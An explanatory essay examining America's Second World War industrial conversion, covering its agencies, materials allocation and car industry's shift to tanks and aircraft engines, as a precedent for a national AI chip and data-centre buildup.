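# America's Second World War industrial conversion as a precedent for an AI buildup

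## What happened between 1940 and 1945, and why is it compared with an AI buildup?

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States turned a largely civilian economy to making arms. Car companies switched from cars to tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines, aircraft firms replaced hand assembly with moving production lines, and the federal government paid for new factories. The whole effort is usually called mobilization, in which a government directs money, materials, labour and plants to one national purpose. Conversion is the part of mobilization that turns existing civilian plants, tools and workers to a different product, though popular accounts often use the word for the whole effort.

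Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in these years because some forecast a similar national AI buildup and others recommend one. An essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, published by the Alexander Hamilton Society, describes the race towards artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most intellectual work) as "an analogous issue of mobilization" to the production crisis of 1940.

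### Three periods

Historians commonly divide the American effort into interwar planning, a "defense period" of rearmament before the country was at war, and the war period. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) follows this division in its study of the car industry for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank.

*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) recounts that American forces fought the First World War largely with French and British munitions, and that in 1920 Congress told the War Department to prepare industry better for the next war. Between 1930 and 1939 the department drafted four industrial mobilization plans, under which civilian factories would make 90 percent of the munitions. It surveyed some 25,000 private plants and judged about 10,000 suitable for war work. From 1938 it also had money for "educational orders",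 contracts that let a manufacturer learn to make a weapon before it was needed in quantity. Winchester estimated that such an order brought its full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year. But military spending from 1931 to 1938 never exceeded about 1.5 percent of GDP, and in 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt rejected the last of the plans because he was unwilling to give control of the economy to the single powerful agency it proposed.

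Wanek dates the defence period from Germany's invasion of Poland in September 1939 to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Army historian Schubert starts it in the spring of 1940, which fits the history of the factories better, since few private firms had changed their capacity much before then. On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked France and the Low Countries. That month Roosevelt called for 50,000 new aircraft, and in June the government adopted a munitions programme to equip an army of 1.2 million by October 1941 and to create production facilities for an army of more than four million. Defence spending rose from $3.6 billion in 1940 to $17.8 billion in 1941, and British orders added to the demand. The country was still formally at peace, and Americans bought 3.8 million cars in 1941.

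The war period runs from December 1941 to August 1945. In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft within the year and set up the War Production Board (WPB) to direct war production. Output grew modestly in the first half of 1942 but very fast by the end of the year. By Gropman's account, it peaked in late 1943 and early 1944. By the summer of 1944 officials were already arguing over how soon factories could return to making civilian goods.

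The starting date matters a good deal for anyone who wants to use the wartime pace as a precedent. The peak came about two years after Pearl Harbor, roughly three and a half years after the German offensive of May 1940, and more than four years after the invasion of Poland.

### Starting stocks and final totals

In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 men. Troops on manoeuvres that year and the next used broomsticks in place of rifles and trucks in place of tanks. The War Department's six munitions arsenals could supply about a tenth of what a force of one million would need. From 1920 to 1935 the Army had built 35 tanks, all with hand tools and each to a different design. When German armour overran France in 1940, the US Army had 18 medium and 10 light tanks ready for combat.

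The rest of American industry looked very different from the arms industry. In 1938, a poor year, American factories made about 2.5 million passenger cars, compared with 1.5 million in all other countries combined. About eight million people were out of work in 1940 and could take new jobs without leaving old ones. Schubert notes that the Depression had also left a great deal of factory capacity idle, but that much of it was obsolete.

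From July 1940 to July 1945 the United States produced 296,429 aircraft and 88,410 tanks, by Wanek's count. The aircraft included 57,561 trainers and about 199,000 bombers, fighters and reconnaissance planes. The WPB table that Gropman reprints lists 86,333 tanks. Gropman attributes such discrepancies mainly to different start and end dates, but that cannot fully explain this one, because the two series also differ by about 1,100 tanks for the calendar year 1942. The gap is a little over 2 percent, too small to affect the comparison with AI. The WPB table also lists nearly 2.5 million trucks and 71,062 naval vessels, nine-tenths of them landing craft.

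Gropman objects to calling any of this a miracle. Total industrial production rose by 25 percent between 1941 and 1945, compared with 53 percent in the peacetime years 1921 to 1925. Those years favor his argument, because rearmament was well under way in 1941 and cutbacks had begun by 1945. From 1941 to the 1944 peak, production rose by 45 percent, compared with 38 percent from 1921 to 1924. Part of his argument still holds, since arms output grew much faster than total output because the country shifted resources to war from other uses. War took less than 2 percent of national output in 1939 and 40 percent in 1944.

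### Converting, building and expanding

Factories came to make arms by three routes, and the phrase "Detroit switched from cars to tanks" runs them together.

Converting existing civilian factories worked best where the military product resembled the civilian one. According to Wanek, trucks, jeeps and many small items came mostly from converted plants, and converted car factories also made components for larger weapons that other plants assembled.

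Ammunition was generally made in new factories, because few civilian factories did similar enough work to be converted. New factories also mattered more for tanks than the popular story suggests. Chrysler assembled its tanks at the Detroit Tank Arsenal, a new plant that the government paid for and owned and Chrysler ran. Wanek concludes that the tank programme relied on such government-owned, contractor-operated plants rather than on full conversion. In October 1941 car companies planned to do most of their defence work in new government-financed facilities (62 percent) rather than in converted ones (38 percent). They made those plans before civilian car production stopped, so the converted share may well have risen afterwards.

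Expansion means that a firm already making a product makes much more of it. Most shipbuilding for the Navy was expansion, and so was much of the aircraft programme. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, American firms built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military, and more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. By weight, output grew 45-fold. The five leading airframe companies employed 3,500 people each on average at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 each at the end of 1943. Floor space for aircraft work grew perhaps twelvefold, so expansion also involved a great deal of construction and can't be sharply separated from new building. The difference is that the company already knew the product. This experience mattered. Despite its resources, Ford got its bomber plant at Willow Run into production later than most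 airframe makers did theirs.

Gropman judges that conversion alone could not have supplied all the munitions. Spending on factory construction was about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. This construction took scarce materials, machinery and labour away from current production. Hacker (2025) adds in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a companion study from Wanek's think tank, that most of the new munitions plants were running before the United States entered the war. The surge of 1942 therefore drew on plants the government had begun building in peacetime.

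### What an AI mobilization would have to produce

A national AI effort would need, above all, AI chips, which are processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It would also need data centres to house the chips and enough electricity to run and cool them. It might also need robots, depending on its purpose. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* sketches a sequence in which AI systems first direct human workers, then run factories where robots have replaced them, and finally build things at atomic scale. If events follow that sequence, AI would raise physical output through robots. A government that wanted AI mainly for software, research or intelligence work could do without most robots.

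Some of this is already happening without a war or a WPB. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the present construction of computing clusters as one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history. It puts the spending of America's biggest technology companies in 2026 at about $670 billion, or some 2 percent of GDP. That share is close to what the United States devoted to its military in 1939, and about a twentieth of what it devoted to the war in 1944. A buildup on the wartime scale would have to draw far more labour and material away from other uses than the present one does.

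Another difference is that the United States starts with a lead in AI, which it did not have in tank production in 1940. That year it made 309 tanks by Gropman's figures, while Britain made 1,400 and Germany 1,450. The journalists Satariano, Mozur and colleagues count about 5,500 American data centres, roughly ten times as many as in the next country, and cite an estimate that American companies control about 80 percent of the world's computing power for AI. However, controlling finished chips does not prove a capacity to make more of them, which is what a mobilization would test.

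The AI products also don't all follow the same wartime route. Data centres are usually built new. Chip output grows when existing chipmakers enlarge their factories or build new ones, which most resembles the expansion of the aircraft firms. Of the products on the list, only robots are an obvious fit for a converted car plant.

### The comparison and what it rests on

The strongest argument for the comparison is that America's wartime conversion shows a rich industrial country can redirect its industry within a few years to a product it wants badly enough, even one it has never mass-produced, and so could do the same for AI. In the spring of 1940 the United States had 28 tanks fit for combat, and before 1939 an order for fifty planes had been a large one for its aircraft industry. The country made about 29,500 tanks in 1943 and more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. Many of these weapons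 came from companies that had never made arms before 1939, and civilian consumption still rose during the war.

Forecasters use the precedent to make numerical estimates as well as for encouragement. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* uses wartime mobilization as one benchmark for growth in robot output, though it acknowledges that the benchmark may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. *How quickly could robots scale up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the scenario *AI 2027* both cite the car companies' move into making tanks and planes. By contrast, Hacker, writing about munitions for a possible war with China, finds the Arsenal of Democracy "more useful as an aspiration than as a model".

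Even if every figure from the 1940s is correct, any inference from them to an AI buildup depends on four other things. The first is the lag between a decision to produce something and a stated level of output. The level must be specified because the first unit, steady production and peak production may be years apart. Hacker notes that interwar planners and industrialists expected mobilization to take 18 months, but that it took several years. A forecast that copies the growth of 1942 but omits the preparation of 1940 and 1941 will predict too fast a buildup.

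The cause of the wartime lag matters as much as its length. A more resolute government could hope to convert industry faster if the delay came mostly from hesitation in Washington and from carmakers reluctant to give up a recovering market. Resolve would have helped much less if the delay came from the time needed to construct buildings and make machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal parts.

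Hacker attributes America's wartime industrial expansion to circumstances that included years of warning, a homeland mostly safe from attack, control of vast raw material supplies and the world's largest reserve of commercial industrial capacity. Hacker considers China the superior manufacturer today by many measures.

The last condition is whether a country's existing plants, tools, materials and skills can be converted to make the new product. A truck factory could make army trucks with modest changes, but it could not make explosives, so the government had to build new plants for those. If AI chips are more like explosives than trucks in this respect, the ammunition plants of 1940 and 1941 are a better guide to an AI buildup than the converted car factories.

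## How did Washington take control of industry?

Whether a more resolute government could have converted industry sooner depends partly on what officials had the power to order. In May 1940 no federal agency could make a car company stop building cars. By February 1942 the War Production Board had ended car production at every company. Between those dates Roosevelt tried three other agencies, but none settled the competition between military and civilian buyers for the same materials and machines.

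### Plans for a war declared on one day

The officers who wrote the Industrial Mobilization Plans of the 1930s had hoped to avoid this kind of improvisation. They proposed a single agency, the War Resources Administration, to add up what the forces needed and move materials from inessential civilian goods to arms. It would start work on "M-Day", the first day of mobilization, which they assumed would also be the day war was declared. Gropman writes that they found an earlier start inconceivable for the United States. They did ask Congress for a law to bring the plan into force in a national emergency short of war, but Congress never passed it. The plan was therefore of little use in the long peacetime rearmament that followed.

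The 1939 version of the Industrial Mobilization Plan ran to 18 pages, plus annexes. In August of that year Roosevelt let the War Department appoint a War Resources Board to review it, led by Edward Stettinius, the chairman of United States Steel. Louis Johnson, the assistant secretary of war, announced that the board would become the controlling agency in wartime. The board endorsed most of the plan, but in November Roosevelt disbanded it and classified its report. The board had no member from organised labour or farming, and critics were calling the plan a scheme to push the country into war and hand the economy to the military. Roosevelt also doubted that Congress would pass the laws the plan required. Gropman thinks it was politically impossible to put the plan into effect in 1939, and still impossible when France fell in 1940.

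The educational orders had more practical effect. The Educational Orders Act of 1938 let the services give a manufacturer a contract without competitive bidding. In return, according to Wanek, the company had to study the weapon's design, suggest changes to make it easier to mass-produce, and acquire what it needed to prove its methods. Congress added $32.5 million to the scheme after Germany invaded Poland. The Army's buyers also learned from the orders how to work with industry. However, a firm that had learned to make a weapon still lacked the floor space and machines to make it in quantity, and the orders did not pay for those on a large scale. The department's plant surveys were useful too, since more than 90 percent of the ordnance contracts negotiated during the war went to firms it had surveyed.

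### Three agencies before the WPB

On 28 May 1940, less than three weeks after Germany attacked in the west, Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission. He did not need a new vote in Congress because the 1916 law authorising such a body was still in force. Its seven members included the former General Motors president William Knudsen, the labour leader Sidney Hillman and Stettinius. They had no chairman, and each reported separately to Roosevelt. Business executives on a token government salary of a dollar a year did much of the work.

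The commission could formally approve contracts, allocate money for new plants and set priorities, but in practice it could only advise and persuade, because the Army and Navy controlled their own purchasing and companies were free to refuse defence work. Roosevelt had also called for 50,000 aircraft, but nobody told the commission which types to build or how many of each.

It did start a $9 billion expansion involving 531 manufacturers, and it promoted a tax rule that let companies write off new defence plants over five years. The rule survived the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10. By the end of 1940, defence and British orders were causing shortages of factory space and materials in nearly every industry, and business leaders, including the chairman of General Motors, were asking for one person to be put in charge.

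Roosevelt responded on 7 January 1941 by creating the Office of Production Management (OPM). He put two people in charge, Knudsen as director general and Hillman as his associate. OPM had a broad mandate to plan mobilization and take "all lawful action necessary" to carry out its plans. From March it ordered aluminium producers to fill defence orders first, and it soon extended similar controls to copper, steel, nickel, rubber and other materials. But it had no say over what the armed services asked for and did not write their contracts. It tried to clear every contract above $50,000, found this unworkable and raised the threshold to $1 million. According to Wanek, OPM also had to wait eight months for the authority to allocate materials across private industry.

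In April 1941 Roosevelt created a rival to OPM, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, under the New Deal official Leon Henderson. Both agencies believed they had the right to cut civilian production. Their quarrel over cars was one reason Roosevelt set up another body, the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, on 28 August. Vice President Henry Wallace chaired it, and Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, ran it.

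This board could decide how to divide materials among the American forces, the allies and civilians, and other agencies had to apply its decisions. In October it stopped nonessential construction and banned copper from almost all civilian products. It also sharply limited production of refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and metal office furniture. But the War and Navy Departments were not subordinate to it, and anyone who disliked a decision could appeal to a department secretary and finally to Roosevelt. Nelson's position was awkward because he worked under Knudsen at OPM but outranked him on priorities.

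The board also had to work with very poor figures. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, which coordinated the two services' buying, had estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of a war. The true requirement was nearly a million tons.

Wanek attributes much of the delay before Pearl Harbor to a lack of authority, but some evidence in the same study suggests that officials were also unwilling to use the power they had. In October 1940 Roosevelt gave the Advisory Commission the power to impose compulsory controls on the distribution of materials to private firms, but the commission never used it. Compulsion was evidently possible in peacetime, because OPM imposed a mandatory cut in car production months before the country entered the war.

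Officials had reasons to be cautious about converting industry. In August 1941 a bill to extend the military draft passed the House by a single vote. Staff at the Office of Production Management (OPM) feared that closing civilian production lines before defence contracts could absorb the workers would cause mass unemployment. They also could not say how much civilian output the country needed to give up, because the services had not given them a full statement of requirements.

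### From a 20 percent cut to the last car

The carmakers were the biggest civilian users of steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead. On 17 April 1941 Knudsen called their representatives together and proposed that they make 20 percent fewer passenger cars for six months, starting on 1 August. They largely agreed. The cut was smaller than it sounds, because Knudsen measured it against a twelve-month period of record production. In the final version, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler cut production by 21.5 percent and medium-sized companies by 15 percent, while the smallest firms were exempt.

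Henderson thought this far too little. In July his office announced a compulsory 50 percent cut without consulting OPM, which took the dispute to Roosevelt. In August Roosevelt transferred responsibility for civilian supply from Henderson's office to OPM, and Knudsen announced a compulsory 43 percent cut, to run from August 1941 to July 1942. Wanek notes that one wartime study gives this final cut as 50 percent. The lower figure has better support because it appears in both the official history of the WPB and a recent history of the car industry's war work.

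Even this order would have left more than half of car production in place until the summer of 1942. On the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Nelson and his colleagues agreed that their first task was now to convert the car industry completely. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board (WPB) ordered the companies to stop making passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas. The last car came off the line on 10 February. Within two months the industry's defence work had grown by 46 percent, and by July about 95 percent of the industry had switched to it.

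The order to halt car production came nine months after Knudsen's first proposal. A government determined to stop production in the spring of 1941 might have saved most of that time. But the companies still needed designs, tools and in many cases new buildings before they could make tanks and aircraft, so an earlier halt would not necessarily have gained nine months of weapons production.

The WPB then issued curtailment orders for many other goods. Two of Nelson's orders, in February and May 1942, ended the manufacture of more than 400 civilian products that used iron or steel. By the end of the year, some 60 orders covered nearly 1,000 consumer products. A company that made one of these products had to find war work or close. Many small firms could not get materials and went bankrupt.

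### What the WPB could and could not order

The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates the War Production Board (WPB) from an executive order of 16 January 1942, which also abolished the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board. A second order, eight days later, abolished the Office of Production Management. The WPB lasted until November 1945. Nelson, its chairman, had powers that Knudsen had lacked. He could set production and procurement policy for other departments, decide which construction projects came first, and allocate materials and factories. The other board members only advised him. The WPB could compel any producer to accept a war order and could requisition property.

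These powers were better suited to stopping production than to starting it. An official could ban the manufacture of typewriters, but someone still had to work out what a typewriter factory could make instead. The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of a conference with trade-press editors on 13 February, shows that Nelson expected companies to do much of this work themselves. He told the editors that the country had "wasted the golden months" when it could have enlarged its steel, copper and chemical industries, and now had ten "silver months" to get more out of its existing machines. Firms with idle machinery would have to look for war contractors as they had once looked for customers, he said, because the government could do only a small part of the matching. Another speaker described successful conversions, including a factory that had switched from orange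 squeezers to gauges and one that had switched from hair curlers to clamps for aircraft production.

Bruce Catton, who later handled public relations for Nelson, described a similar scene at OPM a few weeks earlier. In his account, which Gropman quotes, Knudsen asked a meeting of carmakers whether they could make machine guns and, if not, whether they knew anybody who could. Catton was hardly a neutral witness, but the story fits what Nelson told the editors. Twenty months after the rearmament programme began, the civilian agencies still did not reliably know which factories could make which weapons.

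### Why priority ratings lost their force

Officials also needed a way to decide who got scarce materials. They began with priority ratings, which the Army and Navy Munitions Board introduced in June 1940. A rating was a grade attached to an order, and suppliers filled the orders with the highest grade first. At first the ratings mainly settled competition between the two services, and commercial manufacturers followed them voluntarily. Congress soon gave the president power to put defence contracts ahead of commercial ones, and OPM extended the system to parts of civilian industry.

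A rating gave a buyer a place in the queue but did not reserve any metal. That worked while urgent orders were few. For example, if a mill can roll 100 tons of steel in a month and its top-rated orders total 40 tons, it can fill them all and sell the other 60 tons to other buyers. If those orders total 150 tons, the top rating is no longer enough to determine who gets the steel, and every buyer has a reason to ask for a higher rating.

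So many military orders carried the top priority rating, A-1, that officials created A-1-A above it. Too many orders then received A-1-A, so officials divided it into ten steps, from A-1-A to A-1-J. When those filled up too, they added an AA band on top, and then the system broke down. The military bodies that assigned most of the ratings wanted their own weapons first, and nobody had to check whether the total of highly rated orders exceeded the supply. The Supply Priorities and Allocations Board had recognised in 1941 that allocating quantities of material would work better than ranking orders, but it did not last long enough to build such a system.

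The first attempt at such a system was the Production Requirements Plan, which began as a voluntary scheme in November 1941. The WPB made it the main method in 1942. Every quarter each manufacturer told the WPB how much material it needed, and the WPB decided how much it could have. Officials called this "horizontal" allocation because the WPB dealt directly with every plant, whether the plant assembled tanks or made bolts for them.

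The weaknesses were obvious by the summer of 1942. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record that on 27 August Robert Nathan, the economist who chaired the committee, said the forms took too long to process and stock figures were out of date by the time anybody used them. Worse, the WPB could not tell whether a factory was making more of something than the weapons programme needed, because usually only the main contractor had the schedule for the finished weapon. A subcontractor could truthfully report that it needed steel for 1,000 gearboxes while the assembly plant had enough armour for only 600 tanks, and the form would not show the mismatch.

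### How large a programme could the economy carry?

No method of sharing out materials would have worked if the whole programme was too big, and Nathan's committee was convinced it was. Nelson had set up the committee in February 1942 to look for problems about six months ahead. The economist Simon Kuznets ran its research section. The committee relied on other offices, including the WPB's Statistics Division under Stacy May, for detailed figures.

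At its first meeting, the committee considered an analysis that expressed the arms programme in dollars, raw materials and workers. The analysis compared these amounts with the economy's likely output to estimate how much was left for munitions and war construction, which came to about 37 percent of national income in 1942 and 48 percent in 1943.

| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | $105–110 billion | about $125 billion |
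| Munitions and war construction judged feasible | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| What the government or the services wanted | $47 billion | about $110 billion |

The munitions programme for 1942 outgrew the estimate. In December 1941 the government had scheduled $27 billion of munitions for the coming year. Equipping an army of 3.6 million would add $8 billion, keeping the total well below $40 billion. Officials then enlarged the programmes for allied aid, merchant ships, naval vessels and new factories, which raised the total to $47 billion. Nelson knew that this exceeded the estimate and decided to aim for it anyway.

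The gap for 1943 was much larger. Wanek puts the services' requests at $110 billion, while the committee's figure was $60 billion. The committee's figure left out soldiers' pay and food, but these came to only another $10 billion, so a difference in what the two figures covered is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The economists objected that overambitious targets wasted materials. If every programme goes ahead at full speed and there is enough metal for only two thirds of them, the country gets half-finished ships, engines without airframes, and factories with nothing to process, rather than two thirds of the planned number of each weapon. Gropman cites the economic historian Alan Milward, who found that the government helped to build new plants that had no chance of getting the raw materials they needed. By September 1942 Nathan and Fred Searls, another member of the committee, regarded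 unnecessary construction as the most serious waste.

That summer Kuznets wrote a second analysis, which concluded that no single organisation was responsible for setting the size of the programme. Each procurement agency set its own objectives, and nobody checked whether the economy could meet them all. Estimates put steel supply 11 percent short of requirements in the last quarter of 1942, and copper demand about 20 percent above supply for the eighteen months to the end of 1943. Kuznets wanted civilian and military representatives to decide jointly what was feasible.

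The Army objected, and in September Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who commanded its Services of Supply, sent the committee written criticisms. Nathan replied that Somervell had failed to grasp the importance of bringing the programme within feasible limits and putting a high-ranking body in charge of balancing it. The committee then stated that production and strategy overlapped too much for separate groups to decide them. This suggests that the two sides were arguing about who should make the decisions as well as how much could be produced. Army leaders did not want civilian economists to have a say in how many tanks the war required, and they tended to see the WPB as a defender of civilian comforts.

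The optimists were sometimes right. When Roosevelt announced armed forces of 10.8 million, Nelson doubted that industry could supply so many. The forces eventually exceeded that figure by more than a million, and industry supplied them well. But other goals were too high. Roosevelt had asked for 125,000 aircraft in 1943, and the country did not make that many in any year of the war.

After several rounds of revision, the WPB and the services reduced the 1943 programme from $110 billion to about $80 billion, which they considered "within the realms of possible accomplishment". The economists had won their main argument, that the programme had to fit the economy, but the new total was still well above their February estimate.

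### One allotment of steel

On 3 September 1942 the committee also recommended "vertical" allocation as a way to hold the services to a feasible total. The WPB would give materials to the agencies that ordered weapons, which would pass them to their contractors. The WPB announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943), the plan came partly into operation on 1 April 1943 and fully into force on 1 July.

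The Controlled Materials Plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. The bodies that could claim a share of these metals were called claimant agencies. At first there were seven, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply. By the summer of 1943 there were fourteen, including the Department of Agriculture and the National Housing Agency.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) describes how Washington allotted steel to factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Army wants 500 tanks in one quarter. The company that assembles them first draws up a bill of materials, which lists the metal needed for one tank, including metal that will end up as scrap and, with some exceptions, the metal in parts bought from other firms. Here it comes to 40 tons of steel per tank. The company may also have to state the lead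 time, the number of months between the steel leaving its supplier and the Army accepting the finished tank. If the lead time is three months, tanks due in the autumn need steel in the summer.

The War Department multiplies 40 tons by 500 and gets 20,000 tons. It adds the steel for its trucks, guns, shells and everything else, and sends the total to the WPB. The WPB's Requirements Committee, on which every claimant agency has a representative, compares all the agencies' totals with the steel the mills can supply. Demand exceeds supply, so the War Department receives nine tenths of what it asked for.

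The department must now either protect tank production and make fewer trucks, or cut everything by a tenth. If it cuts everything, it allots 18,000 tons to the tank company and approves a schedule of 450 tanks. The company keeps 11,000 tons for its own purchases and passes 7,000 tons to its subcontractors, which may divide their shares among their own suppliers. No agency or company can pass on more than it has received. Each firm can then order steel from a mill up to the amount of its allotment, while the WPB's steel branch tells the mills what shapes to produce or ship.

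This removed the incentive that had ruined the priority ratings. Once a tank programme had its allotment, it gained nothing from a higher rating, because ratings no longer affected deliveries of the three metals. Other materials stayed under the old system. The plan also gave the services a reason to make realistic requests. According to a post-war study quoted by Gropman, one of the plan's main purposes was to cut the arms programme "to realistic proportions" by expressing every project in units that officials could add up. Tons of steel were better for this than dollars, since Congress could always vote more money.

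The plan required officials to allot thirteen categories of carbon steel and ten of alloy steel separately, and the paperwork occupied many thousands of people. Wanek thinks the reformed system probably spared the car industry worse disruption, which is plausible for 1943 and 1944, but the plan came too late to explain the rapid growth of output in 1942.

A government could in principle ration AI chips in a similar way, with federal agencies as claimants and data-centre operators as their contractors. The wartime plan worked because most weapons used the same three metals and the WPB could give orders to the mills that supplied them. An American agency could divide up the chips that reached the United States, but it could not give orders to a chip factory abroad.

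### Who bought the weapons

Through all these changes, the Army and Navy kept buying their own weapons. Nelson's charter gave him general direction of war procurement, and a Senate committee under Harry Truman later concluded that he could have taken it over completely. Instead, in March and April 1942, he issued orders that left purchasing to the Army and Navy, subject to the WPB's policies. They made full use of their purchasing authority but paid less attention to those policies.

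Nelson gave two reasons for leaving procurement with the armed services. Many of the WPB's officials came from the companies that made the weapons, and they would have been buying from their former employers. Training civilians to do the work would also have taken too long. Gropman is sympathetic and doubts that the services would have accepted a move to civilian procurement in the middle of a war. Britain did put munitions procurement in civilian hands, so the American arrangement was not the only one possible.

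The War Department awarded far more contracts than industry could fulfil and ordered plants that nobody needed. Locomotive works switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and truck plants began making aircraft, which caused a truck shortage. The Controlled Materials Plan limited the total amount of metal that the armed services could claim, but they still decided what to build with it.

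Nelson also failed to gain control of labour. Roosevelt offered him authority over the War Manpower Commission, which directed workers to war industries, but Nelson let it remain independent. Disputes between the agencies therefore kept going to Roosevelt, who had little time for them. In May 1943, six months before war production peaked, Roosevelt finally created an Office of War Mobilization above all the other agencies. He put James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice whom he trusted, in charge. The office was close to the single authority that the Army's planners had proposed before the war.

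## What did it take for car companies to make tanks and bombers?

The WPB could order a car company to stop making cars, but officials, carmakers and unions had been arguing since 1940 about how much of the industry's plant could make anything else. According to Wanek, early estimates ran from 15 to 50 percent, with the carmakers' own figures at the low end. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of The Army Air Forces in World War II, reports that the companies maintained that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while labour leaders and the firms that built machine tools put the figure at 50 percent.

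### The dispute over conversion

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the United Automobile Workers union, proposed that the car industry build 500 fighter planes a day without making fewer cars. He argued that half of the industry's capacity was idle, that its engine plants could readily switch to aircraft engines, and that it already had the tools and skilled workers to make wings and fuselages. Under his plan, the companies would pool their machine tools, and a board that included union representatives would oversee them. Carmakers thought the plan technically unsound and disliked the idea of unions helping to manage production. Aircraft makers, who had long feared competition from Detroit, did not want it either. By the end of January 1941 the government had stopped considering it.

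The plan had weaknesses. The Air Corps already had enough capacity for fighters, or could easily get it, and its main problem was bombers. Making one fighter in such numbers also meant freezing its design, and the official historians thought freezing the 1940 models might have been disastrous. They also doubted that such a large programme could have left car production unaffected.

But Reuther was closer to the truth about the tools than the companies were. By June 1942 about 66 percent of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work, more than four times the companies' highest estimate. War work included army trucks, so this does not prove that two thirds of the tools could have made aircraft.

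Truman's Senate committee noted that the carmakers changed their position only after the government had made car production impossible. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, told the committee that they had supplied inaccurate figures early on. Wanek found no direct evidence that they did so deliberately. An innocent explanation is that in 1940 a company could reasonably have based its figures on what it could spare while still making cars, a limit that no longer applied in 1942, when it had no cars to make.

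Competition also discouraged conversion. By January 1941 both the Air Corps and OPM had concluded that no carmaker would convert its plants and give up its place in the market unless all its competitors converted too. Only an order that applied to every company could remove that obstacle, and the government did not issue one until the following winter.

In the meantime the government paid for new plants, although the original plan was to use existing ones. In October 1940, as Time's *Aircraft Big Bill Speaks* reported, Knudsen told 69 car industry leaders in Detroit that their companies would make parts for 12,000 new bombers using their existing buildings and tools, and that aircraft firms would assemble the planes. Then, in January 1941, OPM decided not to cut car production in the first half of the year. The larger companies could now argue that they needed new plants and tools to meet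 their commitments, and the government agreed to many of their requests. General Oliver Echols of the Air Corps complained that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were asking for new facilities while machines stood idle at weaker firms such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige.

The 62 to 38 percent split between new and converted plants in the companies' plans of October 1941 owed much to the government's decision to let car production continue, as well as to the technical limits of car plants. It is a better guide to what happens when a government rearms in peacetime, while its manufacturers are enjoying their best market in years, than to how much of the industry could have converted in an all-out war. A government that began an AI buildup without cutting civilian production would be in much the same position as the American government was then.

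### Trucks, guns and engines

Car companies found it easiest to supply the military with products they already made. According to The Army Air Forces in World War II, the industry delivered $142 million of war products in 1940, less than 5 percent of the value of its cars and trucks. Motor vehicles and parts, which needed little or no conversion, made up more than 70 percent of those war deliveries. In 1941 war deliveries rose to $933 million, and vehicles and parts still made up more than half.

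Guns were less familiar, but companies could divide them into small parts and spread the work among existing factories. The local history site Detroit 1967 records that Chrysler made more than 60,000 Bofors anti-aircraft guns and 120,000 barrels for them. Eleven Chrysler factories and 2,000 subcontractors took part.

Aircraft engines came next in difficulty. An aircraft engine is much more like a car engine than an airframe is like a car body, so the government first brought the carmakers into the aircraft programme to make engines. In June 1940 Knudsen asked Ford to build the Rolls-Royce Merlin, but Henry Ford refused to make engines for the British, and Packard took the contract. Ford later agreed to make engines designed by the American firm Pratt & Whitney.

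For these early contracts, Packard used an empty plant in Detroit, and Ford, Buick and Studebaker built new plants, rather than converting working car factories. The car companies went on to make well over half of the aircraft engines the country produced between July 1940 and August 1945, and probably two thirds of those for combat aircraft.

Car companies built a much smaller share of complete aircraft. Only Ford and Eastern Aircraft, a division of General Motors, assembled them on a large scale. Firms building another company's design under licence, mostly carmakers, produced almost 10 percent of airframes by weight. Subcontractors, also mostly from the car industry, made about 30 percent.

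Car plants had room for many of a bomber's parts, but in October 1940 the Air Corps judged that they lacked the floor space and clearances for large-scale aircraft assembly. Tanks posed a similar problem because of their weight. For both products, the usual solution was to build a new plant for final assembly and supply it with parts from older factories.

### The Detroit Tank Arsenal

The Army first looked to locomotive builders for its tanks. These companies were used to heavy machinery but made only a few specialised machines at a time, and Knudsen wanted a company experienced in mass production. In June 1940 he telephoned Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, to ask whether the company could make tanks. *Enough and On Time*, a history of the arsenal (Bos and Talbot, 2001), retells a legend that Keller said yes and then asked where he could see one.

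In 1940 the Army also gave tank contracts to American Locomotive and Baldwin Locomotive, and plants run by the car industry eventually made only slightly more than half of the country's tanks. Chrysler's arsenal alone made 22,234, about a quarter of the total and nearly as many as all of German industry.

Chrysler had no experience with heavy equipment. Its engineers went to the Army's arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois, to see a tank and came back with 186 pounds of blueprints. They then had every part made in wood and assembled a full-size model. Lankton (1984) reports that this took about two weeks in *Historic Properties Report*, a survey of the arsenal for the Army, while Bos and Talbot report four and a half weeks.

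The next stage was process planning, which means working out the operations needed to make a product, their order, and the tools and space each requires. A master mechanic named Edward Hunt led about 180 colleagues in this work, seven days a week, before Chrysler had a contract. They listed the equipment and laid out the machines in little more than a month. They gave their specifications to the firm of the architect Albert Kahn, who had designed some of the best-known car factories, and his staff designed a building to fit the process.

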